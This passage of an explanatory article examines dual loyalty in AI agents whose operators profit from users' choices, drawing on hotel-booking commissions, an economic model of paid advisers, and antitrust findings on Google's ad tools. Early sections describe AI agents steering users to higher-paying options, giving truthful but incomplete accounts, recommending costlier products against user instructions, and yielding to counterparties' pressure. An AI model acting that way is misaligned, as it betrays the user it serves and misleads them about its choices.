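# Dual loyalty in AI agents run by companies that profit from their users' choices

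## What is dual loyalty in an AI agent?

An agent has dual loyalty when it acts for one party while answering to another whose interests differ. For example, a mortgage broker has dual loyalty when they advise a house buyer and take a fee from the lender. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to make choices and act for someone, such as by buying, booking or negotiating. It has dual loyalty when the company that runs it earns more from some choices than from others.

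A user asks an AI agent to book a room near a conference centre for no more than $250 a night. Two hotels qualify. One is five minutes' walk from the venue and pays the company behind the agent $30 for the booking. The other is fifteen minutes away, serves a better breakfast and pays $40. The agent books the second hotel and tells the user, truthfully, that the room is within budget and has good reviews. The better breakfast or the extra $10 may have decided the choice, but the user, who never saw the other hotel or either payment, cannot tell which.

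The *user* is the person or firm the agent acts for, whom lawyers call the *principal*. The *vendor* is the company that operates the agent and can change how it behaves. A *commission* here means any payment or advantage the vendor gains when the user picks a particular option, including the hotel's $40 and the extra sales when an agent sends its user to the vendor's own shop. *Steering* means moving the user's choice towards an option because it pays the vendor, not because it suits the user. A vendor can be in a position of dual loyalty for years without steering.

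The two payments are invented, but the practice behind them is common. Booking.com explains in *How we work* (updated May 2025) that hotels pay it a commission after each stay, that "Preferred Partners" pay a higher one, and that the size of the commission can influence a hotel's place in the search results. Expedia says in *How our sort order works* that, among properties with similar offers, those that pay more may appear higher. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Ranking Boosts Harm Consumers and Competition?* (2023) uses about 443,000 listings collected from one large travel site in the autumn of 2020. About 37% of the hotels paid extra commission for a permanent boost, and those hotels filled 85.5% of the places on the first page. This is partly because popular hotels buy boosts more often. But after adjusting for price, reviews and other visible traits, the authority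 still estimated that a permanent and a temporary boost together would lift an average hotel in a large city from 397th place to 114th.

Travel companies are moving from ranked lists to agents that can book for the user. Kayak's co-founders launched the assistant Lola in autumn 2026, as Motta (2026) reports in *Lola, i co-founder di Kayak lanciano un assistente AI*. Booking.com backs Lola, which searches, compares and books within one chat and comes in free and subscription versions, according to 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026). Google has confirmed limited US tests of its own hotel-booking agent, with Booking.com's parent company among the first partners, as Corry (2026) reports in *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units*. Neither launch is evidence of steering, but an agent that goes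 ahead and books leaves a traveller much less to inspect than a ranked list, which a distrustful traveller can sort by price or scroll down.

### Errors, advertisements and outside pressure

Describing an AI agent as loyal does not have to mean that it has feelings or aims. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, treats the agent as a function that takes in a context and a set of prices and returns a recommendation. In these terms, the agent steers if different commissions would have changed its recommendation while all the user's needs stayed the same.

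That test separates steering from plain error. An agent may misread a date or confirm a room that the hotel has already sold; 24matins lists wrong bookings and inaccurate confirmations among the known weaknesses of such agents. There is no reason to expect these mistakes to favour the hotel with the higher commission. But an error can turn into disloyalty. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), which applies the law of trusted advisers to AI developers, classes reliance on an imperfect measure of users' interests as a problem of competence. It becomes a problem of loyalty when the developer knows about the failure and leaves it alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. A bug that happens to send users to expensive hotels could likewise become a loyalty problem if the vendor found it and left it in place for the revenue.

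Open advertising is different again. When a hotel pays for a reserved place and the site marks it "Ad", the user knows the hotel paid for it and can give it less weight. The Danish authority distinguishes such slots from boosts, which change the ordinary ranking. Only the boosts resemble steering, because the user takes the ordinary ranking for the site's judgment of what fits. Some labels are unclear, though. Booking.com marks its higher-paying Preferred Partners with a thumbs-up badge, which a traveller who has not read the company's explanation could easily take for praise. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on conversational agents, says more generally that conflicts are likely when users do not know an agent's incentives.

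Outside sellers can also get an agent to act against its user without the vendor's help. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) examines agents that deal with other people, such as a procurement agent bargaining with a supplier, and notes that the other side can flatter, press or invent urgency to win concessions the user never authorised. In those cases both the vendor and the user want the agent to hold firm, so the vendor has good reason to fix the weakness, whereas under dual loyalty the vendor profits from it. The two problems merge if the supplier pays the vendor instead of flattering the agent, because the vendor then profits from the supplier's influence.

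A merchant's own sales agent is loyal only to the merchant, and the buyer can know this. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) recommends that brands run separate agents with a disclosed commercial role and leave general-purpose assistants free to compare brands with no stake in any one merchant's revenue. The difficult case is an agent that presents itself as working for the buyer while the company that runs it takes money from the seller.

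### The principal-agent problem

Economists have studied this problem among humans for decades as the *principal-agent problem*. A principal gives a task to an agent with different interests and cannot fully check the result. One obstacle is *hidden information*, which the agent has and the principal lacks, such as which hotels were available, how well each fits and what each pays. Another is *hidden action*, which means the principal cannot watch the work and so does not know how many hotels the agent compared. Neither does harm while both parties want the same outcome. Personal AI agents widen the gap in knowledge because users give them their budgets, habits and messages. *Et Tu, Brute?* describes one result, an agent that recommends more expensive products to users whose data suggest they are wealthy, even after the user has told it not to.

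*Financial Advice* (2012), by the economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani, presents a simple model of an adviser whom sellers pay. A customer must choose between products A and B, one of which suits the customer better. The adviser studies the customer and estimates the probability, q, that A is the better match. The seller of A pays the adviser x if the customer buys A, and the seller of B pays y if the customer buys B. The adviser also loses m if the customer buys the wrong product.

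Recommending A then earns the adviser x, minus m times the chance that A is wrong: x − (1 − q)m. Recommending B earns y − qm. Setting the two equal gives the value of q at which the adviser switches from B to A:

cutoff = 1/2 − (x − y) / (2m)

An unbiased adviser would recommend A whenever the probability that A was the better match exceeded a cutoff of one half. Suppose A is a hotel that pays the adviser $40 and B is one that pays $30. If a bad match costs the adviser $50, the cutoff falls to 0.40, and the adviser recommends A even when B is somewhat more likely to suit the user. The cutoff is 0.25 if a bad match costs $20, and zero if it costs $10, in which case the adviser recommends A to everybody.

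Only the difference between the commissions matters in this formula. If both hotels paid $40, or both paid $400, the advice would be unbiased. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* (2011), an account of the research for general readers, makes the same point with payments of $1,000 and $10,000. But a uniform percentage still favours the more expensive hotel, because a 15% commission yields $30 on a $200 room and $37.50 on a $250 room. Under the formula, a modest gap in commissions changes the recommendation only when the two hotels suit the customer almost equally well, which is also when the customer is least likely to notice anything wrong.

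A paid adviser may therefore give good advice if the adviser has enough to lose from a bad match between customer and product. Inderst and Ottaviani trace this potential loss to legal liability, reputation, professional codes and ordinary concern for the customer. With an AI agent, most of the loss falls on the vendor, and much of it depends on somebody discovering the bad match.

Commissions can even improve advice. Inderst and Ottaviani's *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2011) models two sellers who offer commissions to an adviser. If their costs are equal, their commissions cancel out and customers get the product that suits them. If one seller has lower costs, it can afford a higher commission, which biases advice towards its product. Requiring advisers to disclose commissions lowers both, but lowers the lower-cost seller's more. Disclosure can therefore reduce efficiency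 when advisers already care a lot about suitability, though it helps when they care little. Efficiency here includes the sellers' gains as well as the customer's, so this defence of commissions is weaker than it may first appear for a user who just wants the right hotel.

The argument from hidden action is more directly in the customer's favour. Finding out whether an unusual product fits a particular person takes effort, and an adviser on a flat fee may not bother. In Inderst and Ottaviani's *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2010), a commission on the unusual product gives the adviser a reason to investigate. The recommendation is then biased but better informed, and customers can be better off overall.

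That holds for customers who are wary of the adviser's motives. Naive customers take the recommendation at face value. In the model, sellers charge them nothing for advice but raise the price of the product and pass part of the increase to the adviser, so these customers pay for advice that looks free. A cap or ban on commissions leaves them better off. Inderst and Ottaviani cite an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore that suggests naivety is common. Subjects estimated the number of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Their estimates were 28% higher when the adviser earned more for high guesses than when the adviser earned more for accurate ones.

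The formula also applies to AI agents, since it requires only a system that weighs commission against suitability. But *Financial Advice* assumes that the customer hears the recommendation before deciding, so a wary customer can refuse. That assumption fails when a user has told an agent to go ahead and book, because the user has given up the chance to refuse.

### The parts of the display advertising market

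Automated tools were making purchases for customers long before AI agents did. The best-documented dispute over whose interests such tools served concerns display advertising, the pictures and text boxes on web pages. The account of the market below follows the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2023) against Google, which eight states joined. Google's ownership of the tools is public knowledge, but the department's claims about Google's conduct are allegations and are marked as such below.

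An *advertiser* wants to show ads, and a *publisher* owns a website with space for them. An *impression* is one showing of one ad to one person. Because each impression costs so little, the industry quotes prices per thousand impressions, or *CPM*. A CPM of $5 means half a cent per impression. Three kinds of software sit between the advertiser and the publisher, and Google owned a leading product in each.

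| Software | What it does | Google's product |
|---|---|---|
| Buying tool | Chooses impressions and bids for advertisers | Google Ads, formerly AdWords (mostly smaller advertisers); DV360 (large advertisers and agencies) |
| Exchange | Collects bids and runs the auction | AdX |
| Ad server | Manages a publisher's space and decides which ad appears | DFP |

A sale of ad space starts when somebody opens a web page. The publisher's ad server checks whether an advertiser has already bought the space directly. If not, it can send an exchange a request with details of the page and the visitor, which the exchange passes on to the buying tools. Each tool checks the impression against its advertisers' instructions and returns a bid. The exchange picks a winner, and the ad server makes the final decision and shows the ad, all while the page loads. The buying tool and the exchange each keep a share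 of the advertiser's money, called the *take rate*.

Google acted for the buyer through Google Ads or DV360 and for the seller through DFP, and it ran the auction between them on AdX. In AI agent terms, the advertiser was a user, the buying tool was the advertiser's agent, and Google was the vendor. The publisher was also Google's customer, and it wanted a high price for its ad space while the advertiser wanted a low one.

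### Why a buyer's representative enters one bid

Until late 2019, AdX ran *second-price auctions*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays about the second-highest bid (on AdX, one cent more). If three advertisers bid CPMs of $5, $4 and $2, the $5 bidder wins and pays $4.01. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it does, so each bidder does best by bidding what the impression is worth to it.

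Now suppose the $5 and $4 bidders use the same buying tool, and the $2 bidder does not. The tool can compare its two clients' bids internally and enter only the higher one. The $5 client then wins and pays $2.01. If the tool enters both bids, the $5 client still wins but pays $4.01. The $4 client loses either way, so the second bid helps neither advertiser and costs one of them an extra $2 per thousand impressions.

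According to the U.S. Department of Justice, rival buying tools entered one bid on AdX, and Google Ads entered two. When the second bid raises the price from $2.01 to $4.01, the publisher gains the extra $2, less fees, and any company that takes a percentage of the sale also earns more. The Justice Department puts AdX's fee at roughly 20%, or about 40 cents on the lower price and 80 cents on the higher one. A company with no stake in the exchange or the publisher has no reason to have its buying tool enter the second bid.

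### How far the comparison reaches

For detecting disloyalty, the advertiser is in much the same position as a person who uses a booking agent. By the department's count, publishers in the United States sell more than 13 billion display ads a day, too many for anyone to review each purchase. Advertisers set a budget, a maximum price and some targets, and the tool buys the ads. The department calls Google Ads a "black box" to its customers because advertisers generally paid per click while the tool bought by the impression, so they did not see what any single impression had cost. The hotel user likewise sets dates and a budget, then sees a confirmation.

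The Google Ads customers were businesses, however, and the larger ones had their own agencies and data. If firms with money at stake and staff to watch it struggled to spot a tool working against them, private users of AI agents are unlikely to do better unaided. But many of the customers were small firms, and a traveller has one advantage over all of them. After sleeping in the room, the traveller can judge whether it was good, though not whether the other hotel would have been better.

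Google's dominance also limits the comparison, because evidence of its conduct cannot by itself establish what a vendor with strong rivals would do. The department alleges that by 2015 Google itself put DFP's share of the publisher ad server market at 90%, and a customer with no alternative has little power to punish a vendor. Several companies offer AI agents, so a user who suspects one of steering can switch to another. This should raise the cost of steering, the m in Inderst and Ottaviani's formula, but only to the extent that users have grounds for suspicion.

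The last difference is that favouritism is harder to detect in conversation than in an auction. Anyone with the auction records can work out an overpayment to the cent, as in the example above. A booking agent can favour a hotel by mentioning it first, leaving out its rival or calling a fifteen-minute walk "close to the venue". Price records would not show this, and a user who asks the agent for its reasons gets an answer from the same system that made the choice.

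## How did Google's ad tools work against their own customers?

Google changed the bids, fees and auction rules in its advertising tools many times between 2009 and 2019, often without telling the customers who used them. Some changes cost advertisers money, some cost publishers money, and a few moved money from one group to the other while strengthening Google's exchange.

The evidence for these changes varies in strength. Most of the detail about the buying tools comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint, which quotes Google's internal documents at length but gives only one side's account. Judge Leonie Brinkema, who tried that case, ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). She found no violation in the third market named in the complaint, advertiser networks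 such as Google Ads. The European Commission (2025) found that Google had favoured AdX through both its ad server and its buying tools. Google said it would appeal, according to Engadget's *EU fines Google $3.5 billion over adtech antitrust violations*.

### Two bids from one buying tool

Google Ads estimates how likely the visitor is to click and uses that to convert the most an advertiser will pay per click into a value per thousand impressions (CPM). If an advertiser will pay $0.50 a click and the tool estimates two clicks per thousand impressions, the CPM is $1.00. The tool ranks its advertisers in an internal auction. Until 2013, it then deducted an expected 14% for Google's fee and sent the two highest remaining values to AdX, where Google kept a further 20%.

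The department alleges that the lower of those two bids raised the price most of the time. In a 2013 study, Google staff found that Google Ads had entered the top two bids in 85% of the auctions it won, so the losing bid of another of its own clients set the price. Years later, staff estimated that if the tool entered a single bid, publishers would lose a revenue boost of 30 to 40% and Google Ads' profit would rise by 50% in the short run. One employee described the practice as a "$3bn yearly check" to publishers, which Google funded by overcharging advertisers.

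Google Ads entered only one bid on the few occasions when it bought from other companies' exchanges. The tool was the same and only the owner of the exchange differed, so the second bid on Google's own exchange is hard to explain as a technical habit. Ari Paparo, a former Google executive, has given a similar account outside the case. In remarks quoted by PPC Land, he says Google was "second pricing themselves" on purpose to prop up its young exchange.

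According to the department, Google did not tell advertisers about the second bid. It sometimes published the average share of spending that reached publishers, but advertisers would not have learned from that figure that Google's own bidding had raised the price on which it took its fee.

The practice has a partial defence. Both bids came from real advertisers who wanted the space, so the publisher received a price that reflected actual demand. That would defend an auctioneer or a seller's representative, but Google Ads was supposed to be buying for advertisers. Google Ads also never charged more than the maximum click price the advertiser had set, and often charged less, sometimes much less. But a traveller who tells an agent to spend no more than $250 has not asked it to make the room cost $250. The claim that Google Ads wronged its advertisers in this way is still an allegation, since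 the violations Brinkema found concern the ad server and the exchange.

### Why Google would give up profit

Submitting only one bid would have made advertising cheaper for Google Ads' customers and more profitable for Google Ads. The department says Google chose not to do this because it wanted to keep publishers.

Suppose a publisher would earn $100 a day from Google Ads' purchases if the tool entered only one bid in each auction. When the tool enters a second bid as well, the publisher earns $130 or $140. AdX's live bids could compete with other offers only inside DFP, so a publisher that moved to another company's ad server would lose the extra money and much of its access to Google's advertisers. Ad servers charge little compared with exchanges, and Google waived the fee for many customers. A rival could therefore offer its ad server for free and still leave the publisher worse off.

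Google in turn kept the business where it charged the most. Each publisher that stayed on DFP brought sales to AdX, and Google collected its 20% fee on them even when the winning advertiser used another company's buying tool. The extra payments to publishers also discouraged new ad servers from entering the market, because a newcomer had no pool of advertisers whose bids it could raise.

This strategy works only if the advertisers who pay for it stay. The department says they had little choice because Google Ads faced no meaningful competition, though it failed to establish a violation in that market. But an advertiser that does not know it is overpaying has little reason to leave, even if it has alternatives. An auditor who looked only at Google Ads' own profit would also have found no motive for the second bid, because the motive was to protect revenue in a different part of the company,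 which Google hoped to do for years.

### Dynamic revenue share and Project Bernanke

In January 2013 Google introduced *dynamic revenue share*, which let Google Ads vary its fee from one impression to the next. Instead of taking an expected 14% from every impression, Google Ads aimed for an average of 14% across each publisher's impressions. It could take less, and so bid higher, when a rival was likely to bid, and take more when it expected no competition. *Project Bernanke* went further later that year by letting Google Ads bid more than the impression was worth to the advertiser. Google staff named it after the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke because it resembled "quantitative easing" for the exchange.

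The department illustrates the change with a chart that Google made. Two Google Ads customers value an impression at CPMs of $1.00 and $0.96. The table shows the bids that each system sends to AdX and the price the publisher gets if nobody else bids. The last two columns show the results under second-price auction rules for two rival bids chosen for illustration.

| Fee system | Google Ads' two bids | No rival bid | Rival bids $0.90 | Rival bids $1.10 |
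|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 14% | $0.86 and $0.83 | Google Ads pays $0.83 | Rival pays $0.86 | Rival pays $0.86 |
| Dynamic revenue share | $0.95 and $0.83 | Google Ads pays $0.83 | Google Ads pays $0.90 | Rival pays $0.95 |
| Project Bernanke | $1.20 and $0.48 | Google Ads pays $0.48 | Google Ads pays $0.90 | Google Ads pays $1.10 |

When no rival bids, the publisher receives $0.83 under the first two systems and $0.48 under Bernanke, which is 42% less. The example leaves out the extra cent that AdX added to the second price and AdX's own fee, usually 20%. After that fee, the publisher would receive about $0.66 under the first two systems and $0.38 under Bernanke.

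Bernanke raised the bid that wins the auction and lowered the one that often sets the price. Google Ads therefore beat more rival bidders, and paid less when it had no rivals. In the last column, Google Ads pays $1.10 for an impression its advertiser values at $1.00, so it has to cover the loss with money from elsewhere.

That money came from the uncontested auctions. For simplicity, suppose Google charges the advertiser a CPM of $1.00 each time. It keeps $0.52 when it pays the publisher $0.48, and loses $0.10 when it pays $1.10. Over two purchases of the first kind and three of the second, Google keeps $0.74 of the $5.00 spent, or about 15%. The average is close to the old fee, although Google took 52% on some impressions and lost 10% on others.

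In Google's simulations, as the department reports them, Bernanke increased advertisers' spending through Google Ads by 20%, that tool's profit by 30%, and AdX's revenue by 8%. Advertisers who used other buying tools won fewer of the valuable impressions, and their spending on AdX fell by 14%.

The effect on Google's own customers was mixed. Publishers whose space attracted several bidders could earn more than before, while those with little competition earned less. Google Ads' advertisers won some contested impressions they would otherwise have lost, but they missed most of a possible saving. If Google had charged $0.48 plus its ordinary 14% fee for the uncontested impression, the advertiser would have paid about $0.56, compared with about $0.97 under the fixed system. The department says Google neither passed on the full benefit of the lower prices nor told advertisers it was using the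 difference to protect its margins.

An advertiser whose purchases were mostly uncontested helped pay for another advertiser's contested ones, and neither had agreed to this. Google can point out that it aimed for the same average take rate for every advertiser, about 32% including AdX's fee, and that many businesses earn more on some sales than on others.

In 2014 *Global Bernanke* extended the averaging from a single publisher to the whole exchange. Until then, Google had to return what it took from a publisher's uncontested impressions by paying more for that publisher's contested ones. Now it could take more from a small site and spend the money on a large one. The department says that Google favoured publishers that might switch to another ad server. Of the others, Google wrote in a document that it was "unlikely they can do better on another network". All of these claims, from dynamic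 revenue share to Global Bernanke, are allegations from the complaint.

### First Look and Last Look

On the selling side, Google controlled the order in which DFP requested offers. Publishers had traditionally ranked their other sources of advertising by the average price each had paid, and the ad server went down the list until one bought the impression. A feature called *dynamic allocation* let only one exchange, AdX, make a live bid first, an advantage known as the *First Look*.

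Suppose a rival exchange has paid an average of $2.00 per thousand impressions, but one of its advertisers would pay a rate of $3.00 to reach the next visitor. DFP offers the impression to AdX without getting a live bid from the rival exchange, and sells it there if any buyer will pay the $2.00 rate. The publisher loses $1.00 per thousand impressions, and the rival exchange's advertiser loses the chance to bid. In 2014 Google extended the system to impressions that publishers had set aside for advertisers with direct contracts, and publishers could not switch the extension off.

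Dynamic allocation did benefit publishers. DoubleClick, from which Google acquired both DFP and AdX, had promoted it as a way for publishers to find the highest-paying source for each impression. Even one live bid is an improvement on a list of old averages. If the rival exchange would have paid only $1.20 for that visitor, a $2.00 sale through AdX is good for the publisher. The objection is that Google let only its own exchange bid live, when live bids from several exchanges would have served the publisher better.

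From about 2015, publishers got such bids by adding code to the header of their web pages. The code ran an auction among several exchanges before the page contacted DFP. In a 2016 presentation, Google staff credited this practice, called *header bidding*, with raising publishers' revenue by 30 to 40%. But it made pages load somewhat more slowly, and publishers had to create thousands of entries in DFP to make it work.

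DFP passed the winning header bid to AdX as a price to beat. This practice, called the *Last Look*, let AdX see its competitors' best offer before making its own. If the best header bid was $3.00 and an AdX buyer valued the impression at $5.00, the buyer could win it for $3.00. If the buyer had needed to bid without seeing the header bid, it might have offered $4.00 to be safe. The bidder on the rival exchange might also have gone higher than $3.00, but it couldn't bid again.

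The main point in Last Look's favour is that the publisher never received less than the best header bid. A single second-price auction among all these buyers would also have produced $3.00. Under Last Look, however, the rivals had to bid blind while AdX's buyers could wait. This gave an advantage to AdX, which Google owned along with the ad server.

Judge Brinkema found that Last Look had entrenched Google's monopoly power and harmed its publisher customers, PPC Land reports. The European Commission also examined Last Look and found that DFP had given AdX the value of the best competing bid in advance. In its proposed remedies for the violations the US court found, Google (2025) offered to accept a ban on rebuilding First Look or Last Look.

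### A fee that depended on the rival's bid

Last Look also made it possible for Google to adjust AdX's fee. The standard fee was 20%, but from 2014 Google let it vary between impressions as long as it averaged 20% for each publisher over a month. The department calls this *sell-side dynamic revenue share* to distinguish it from the similar program in Google Ads.

If two impressions would each sell on AdX for a CPM of $1.00, the publisher would receive $0.80 for each after the standard 20% fee. A rival exchange offers $0.90 for the first impression. Google can see this offer, so it cuts its fee to 10%, matches the offer and wins. Nobody else bids for the second impression, and Google raises its fee there to 30%. The publisher receives $0.90 and $0.70, a total of $1.60. Under a fixed fee, the rival would have bought the first impression for $0.90 and AdX would have paid $0.80 for the second,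 giving the publisher $1.70. Google collects $0.40 in fees instead of $0.20, yet its average take rate is still 20%.

A rival exchange could not copy this by lowering its own fees. It did not know which impressions needed a discount or how large it had to be, and AdX could match any discount the rival offered. The department alleges that the first version increased AdX's transactions by more than 11% and brought Google another $105 million a year, almost all of it at the expense of other exchanges. Google later allowed the fee to fall below zero. The version it launched in 2016 raised AdX's profits by almost 5% and reduced what publishers received overall.

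A flexible fee can help a publisher, because a discount may save a sale when an offer falls just short of the publisher's minimum price. Google's fee also still averaged 20%, as it had promised. The department complains that publishers could not judge the arrangement for themselves. Google applied the program by default, and when one large publisher asked about it, Google's representative gave no details and suggested that the effect would be small. PPC Land includes the program in its account of the Commission's published decision, but that account also draws on US court papers and private suits, so it is weak evidence that the Commission itself condemned the practice.

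### Google's buying tools and rival exchanges

Google's buying tools could also help AdX by bidding less often on other exchanges. The European Commission found that Google Ads avoided competing exchanges and placed its bids mainly on AdX. This limited where its advertisers could buy, even when another exchange charged less. AdMeld, a competitor that Google bought in 2011, had typically charged publishers 7% while AdX charged 20%.

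The department alleges that from 2014 Google also punished publishers that gave other exchanges the first chance to buy their ad space. Under a version of Bernanke called *Project Bell*, Google Ads cut its bids on those publishers' space by about 20%. Google warned publishers of the consequences but did not tell advertisers. An advertiser that wanted to appear on one of these sites could lose the impression because of a dispute between Google and the publisher.

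DV360's customers were harder to keep on AdX because they were large advertisers and agencies with more control over their purchases. In early 2017, more than half of their spending went through other exchanges, and much of that money supported header bidding. According to the department, Google first tested having DV360 stop bidding through other exchanges for the ad space of any publisher that used header bidding. Based on the tests, DV360 would lose about 30% of its impressions and revenue. A product manager then suggested that the tool could bid lower instead.

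The result was *Project Poirot*, which Google launched in July 2017. DV360 identified exchanges that had stopped running second-price auctions and cut its bids there, at first by 10 to 40%. A second version, in September 2018, cut some bids by as much as 90%. DV360 did not reduce its bids on AdX.

In the department's example, an advertiser will pay a CPM of up to $1.00. The steps are as follows:

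1. DV360 bids $0.38, $0.42 and $0.40 on three rival exchanges.
2. The exchange with the $0.42 bid wins the header auction, deducts a 15% fee and offers the publisher $0.36.
3. DFP passes the $0.36 to AdX as the price to beat.
4. DV360 bids the full $1.00 on AdX for the same advertiser and wins at $0.36.
5. Google adds AdX's 20% fee, which brings the advertiser's cost to $0.45.

The publisher gets $0.36 either way. The advertiser pays $0.45 for something it could have bought for $0.42, and the sale moves from the rival exchange to Google's. DV360's own fee, which averaged 9%, is the same on any exchange, so it does not affect the comparison.

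Google defended Poirot as a way to protect advertisers from auctions in which a high bid meant a high price. This defense has considerable merit. When the winner pays its own bid, a buyer that bids the full amount an impression is worth to it gains nothing by winning, so a loyal buying tool should bid less. If DV360 had bid the full $1.00 on a rival exchange of that kind, the advertiser would have paid $1.00 and the publisher would have received $0.85 after the 15% fee. Compared with that outcome, Poirot saves the advertiser $0.55. Most of the loss in the department's example therefore falls on the publisher, and the advertiser's complaint is limited to the last three cents.

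Google's defence is weaker on why DV360 exempted AdX. Since 2015, AdX had based some minimum prices on buyers' predicted bids, which also made high bids costly. The department alleges that Google designed this feature so that Poirot would not detect it. A tool designed only to protect advertisers would have applied the same test to every exchange.

Before the launch, Google also forecast a small benefit for advertisers, an extra surplus of about 1% that they would share with Google. Publishers' display revenue from DV360 would fall by more than 10%, and DV360 would buy almost 5% fewer impressions. Some advertisers would fail to spend their budgets because Poirot would lower their bids below a publisher's minimum, even though they were willing to pay it.

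Google enrolled campaigns by default under the name "Optimized Fixed CPM Bidding", and about 1% opted out. The department says Google told advertisers almost nothing about the nature or extent of the cuts, so the low opt-out rate is poor evidence that the others approved.

By the department's account, the first version of Poirot moved about $200 million of spending to AdX and earned Google an additional $40 million in fees. AdX's share of DV360's spending rose from about 40% to 70%. After the second version, DV360's spending on OpenX, a competing exchange, fell 30% from a year earlier, and OpenX laid off about 100 people. Google employees had expected header bidding to force AdX's fee down from 20% to 5%, but the fee stayed at 20% after Poirot.

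In the United States these figures are allegations. The publisher Dotdash Meredith similarly alleges in a private suit that exchanges using header bidding lost 20 to 30% of their revenue while Google's display platform lost 1.9%, PPC Land reports. The European Commission has gone further, publishing a decision that covers DV360's practice of lowering bids on rival exchanges, according to Digiday's *The EC further pushes to rein-in Google's ad tech monopoly* (2026).

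### Unified Pricing Rules

Even after Poirot, publishers had one way to limit AdX's share. DFP let them set different minimum prices, or *floors*, for different buyers. A publisher could ask for $2.00 from AdX and $1.80 from OpenX. If AdX had a buyer at $1.90 and OpenX had one at $1.85, the impression went to OpenX.

The publisher gave up five cents per thousand impressions in this sale, and publishers often had good reason to do so. A publisher might want to reach a volume discount with OpenX or prefer the quality of OpenX's ads. Some publishers did not want to depend on Google. By Google's own count, AdX was already winning 66% of the auctions in which another exchange used header bidding. In slightly under half of the auctions it lost, AdX had bid higher but lost because of a price floor.

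In March 2019 Google announced *Unified Pricing Rules*, which required a publisher to set the same floor for every exchange and buying tool. In the example above, a single floor of $1.80 would send the impression to AdX. According to the department, Google found in internal experiments that under the new rules DV360 won about 32% more impressions on AdX and AdX's revenue rose by 6%.

At the same time, Google was changing AdX to a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. Google argued that this removed the only legitimate reason for separate floors. In a second-price auction, a publisher can use a high floor to make a strong bidder pay more, but in a first-price auction the bidder already pays what it offers. Google also said that uniform floors would make the system simpler and fairer. Some advertisers might well agree, since separate floors can make the highest bidder lose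 to a lower one.

That argument treats each impression as a separate sale, but publishers were managing long-term relationships with several exchanges. Google's staff understood this. One senior product manager wrote that publishers wanted to maximise revenue across their whole business, even if it meant "sacrificing a few pennies" on one sale. Staff also listed lower revenue for some publishers as a risk of the change, and wrote that the main internal goal of the launch was to remove higher floors for AdX.

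Unlike the adjustments to bids and fees, this change was public. Publishers objected at a meeting with Google in April 2019, saying they cared about control as well as revenue, but Google did not change the rules. Publishers could complain because they knew about the change, but few could leave because DFP was so dominant. PPC Land reports that Judge Brinkema found the rules had increased AdX's revenue and the impressions it won, and reduced both for other exchanges. Google later offered in court to withdraw the rules and let publishers set different floors again.

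### Price adjustments in search

The findings on search advertising come from a different case about a different market. When someone searches Google for "running shoes", shoe sellers compete in an auction for the text ads on the results page. Google runs the auction and owns the page, so it doesn't have to pay an outside publisher.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that Google had monopoly power over text ads and had used it to charge higher prices than competition would have allowed. Under the heading "Pricing Knobs", the judge examined the settings Google could use to change what advertisers paid. The court found that Google could profit from raising prices because its exclusive contracts with phone makers and browser developers kept rival search engines from reaching users. It also concluded that those contracts had let Google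 lower the quality of its text ads.

Google could raise the price of an ad without anyone bidding more, because it chose the formula that scored and ranked the bids in its auctions. That formula helped determine how much the winner had to pay to stay ahead of the runner-up. Google generally did not tell advertisers when it changed the formula.

Google argued that its contracts also benefited users and competition, but the court did not accept this as a valid justification. A better argument is that search pricing was less disloyal than the display practices. Paparo, the former Google executive, says that adjusting search auctions to raise revenue "wasn't ethically complicated" because Google owned both sides, and that changing the rules between an advertiser and a publisher who are both clients is a different matter. Search advertisers knew they were buying from Google. Still, many of them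 used Google Ads and relied on it to buy within their limits, while Google adjusted the prices the tool would pay.

The same court also considered SA360, a Google tool that lets advertisers manage search ads across several companies, including Microsoft. A group of states claimed that Google had harmed competition by failing to give Microsoft's ads the same features in SA360 as its own. The court ruled for Google, holding that antitrust law did not require it to offer equal features and that the states had not proved harm to competition. The tool could therefore have been less useful to advertisers who wanted to spend more with Microsoft, even though Google had not violated antitrust law.

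## What did courts and regulators decide about Google's ad tools?

A US court and the European Commission have both found that Google broke competition law with its advertising tools, but neither has made Google sell any of them. In September 2026 the US court ordered six years of supervised rules instead of a break-up. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, and a year later it had not decided whether to demand a sale. Both cases were about harm to competition, but in a third case, Texas and other states also accuse Google of deceiving its customers, which is closer to a charge of disloyalty.

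### Two monopolies and a failed claim

Judge Brinkema heard the US case in September 2024 without a jury and ruled on 17 April 2025. According to the Department of Justice's summary, she found that Google had unlawfully acquired and maintained monopoly power in two markets, publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. Both markets cover only "open-web display" advertising, which leaves out search results, social media, mobile apps and streaming television. She also found that Google had illegally tied together its ad server, DFP, and its ad exchange, AdX.

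A company ties two products when customers who want one have to take the other as well. Here, publishers that wanted AdX's live bids had to use DFP.

The department's third claim concerned Google Ads. The department argued that such tools formed a distinct market, which it called advertiser ad networks. In a monopoly case, the plaintiff must prove that a distinct market exists and that the defendant has monopoly power in it before the court considers whether the defendant gained or kept that power unlawfully. Brinkema held that the department had not proved that its proposed market existed, so the claim failed at the first step.

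Advertisers therefore have no ruling on their main grievance, that their own buying tool worked against them. The decision does not prove that Google Ads raised the prices they paid, or that the tool was loyal to them. When the Department of Justice announced its victory, it quoted a sentence in which the court listed publishers, the competitive process and people who read the open web as having suffered, but not advertisers.

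Advertisers did lose money in another way. Brinkema found that AdX's 20% fee was higher than competition would have allowed, and an economist for the plaintiffs testified that advertisers and publishers shared the cost. If competition would have cut the fee to 10%, the excess on a $1.00 CPM would be $0.10, and the advertiser would pay part of it. But an advertiser that bought on AdX through another company's tool would have paid it too. The loss came from the exchange's high fee and would have occurred even if Google Ads had served its clients perfectly.

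### A sale or a set of rules

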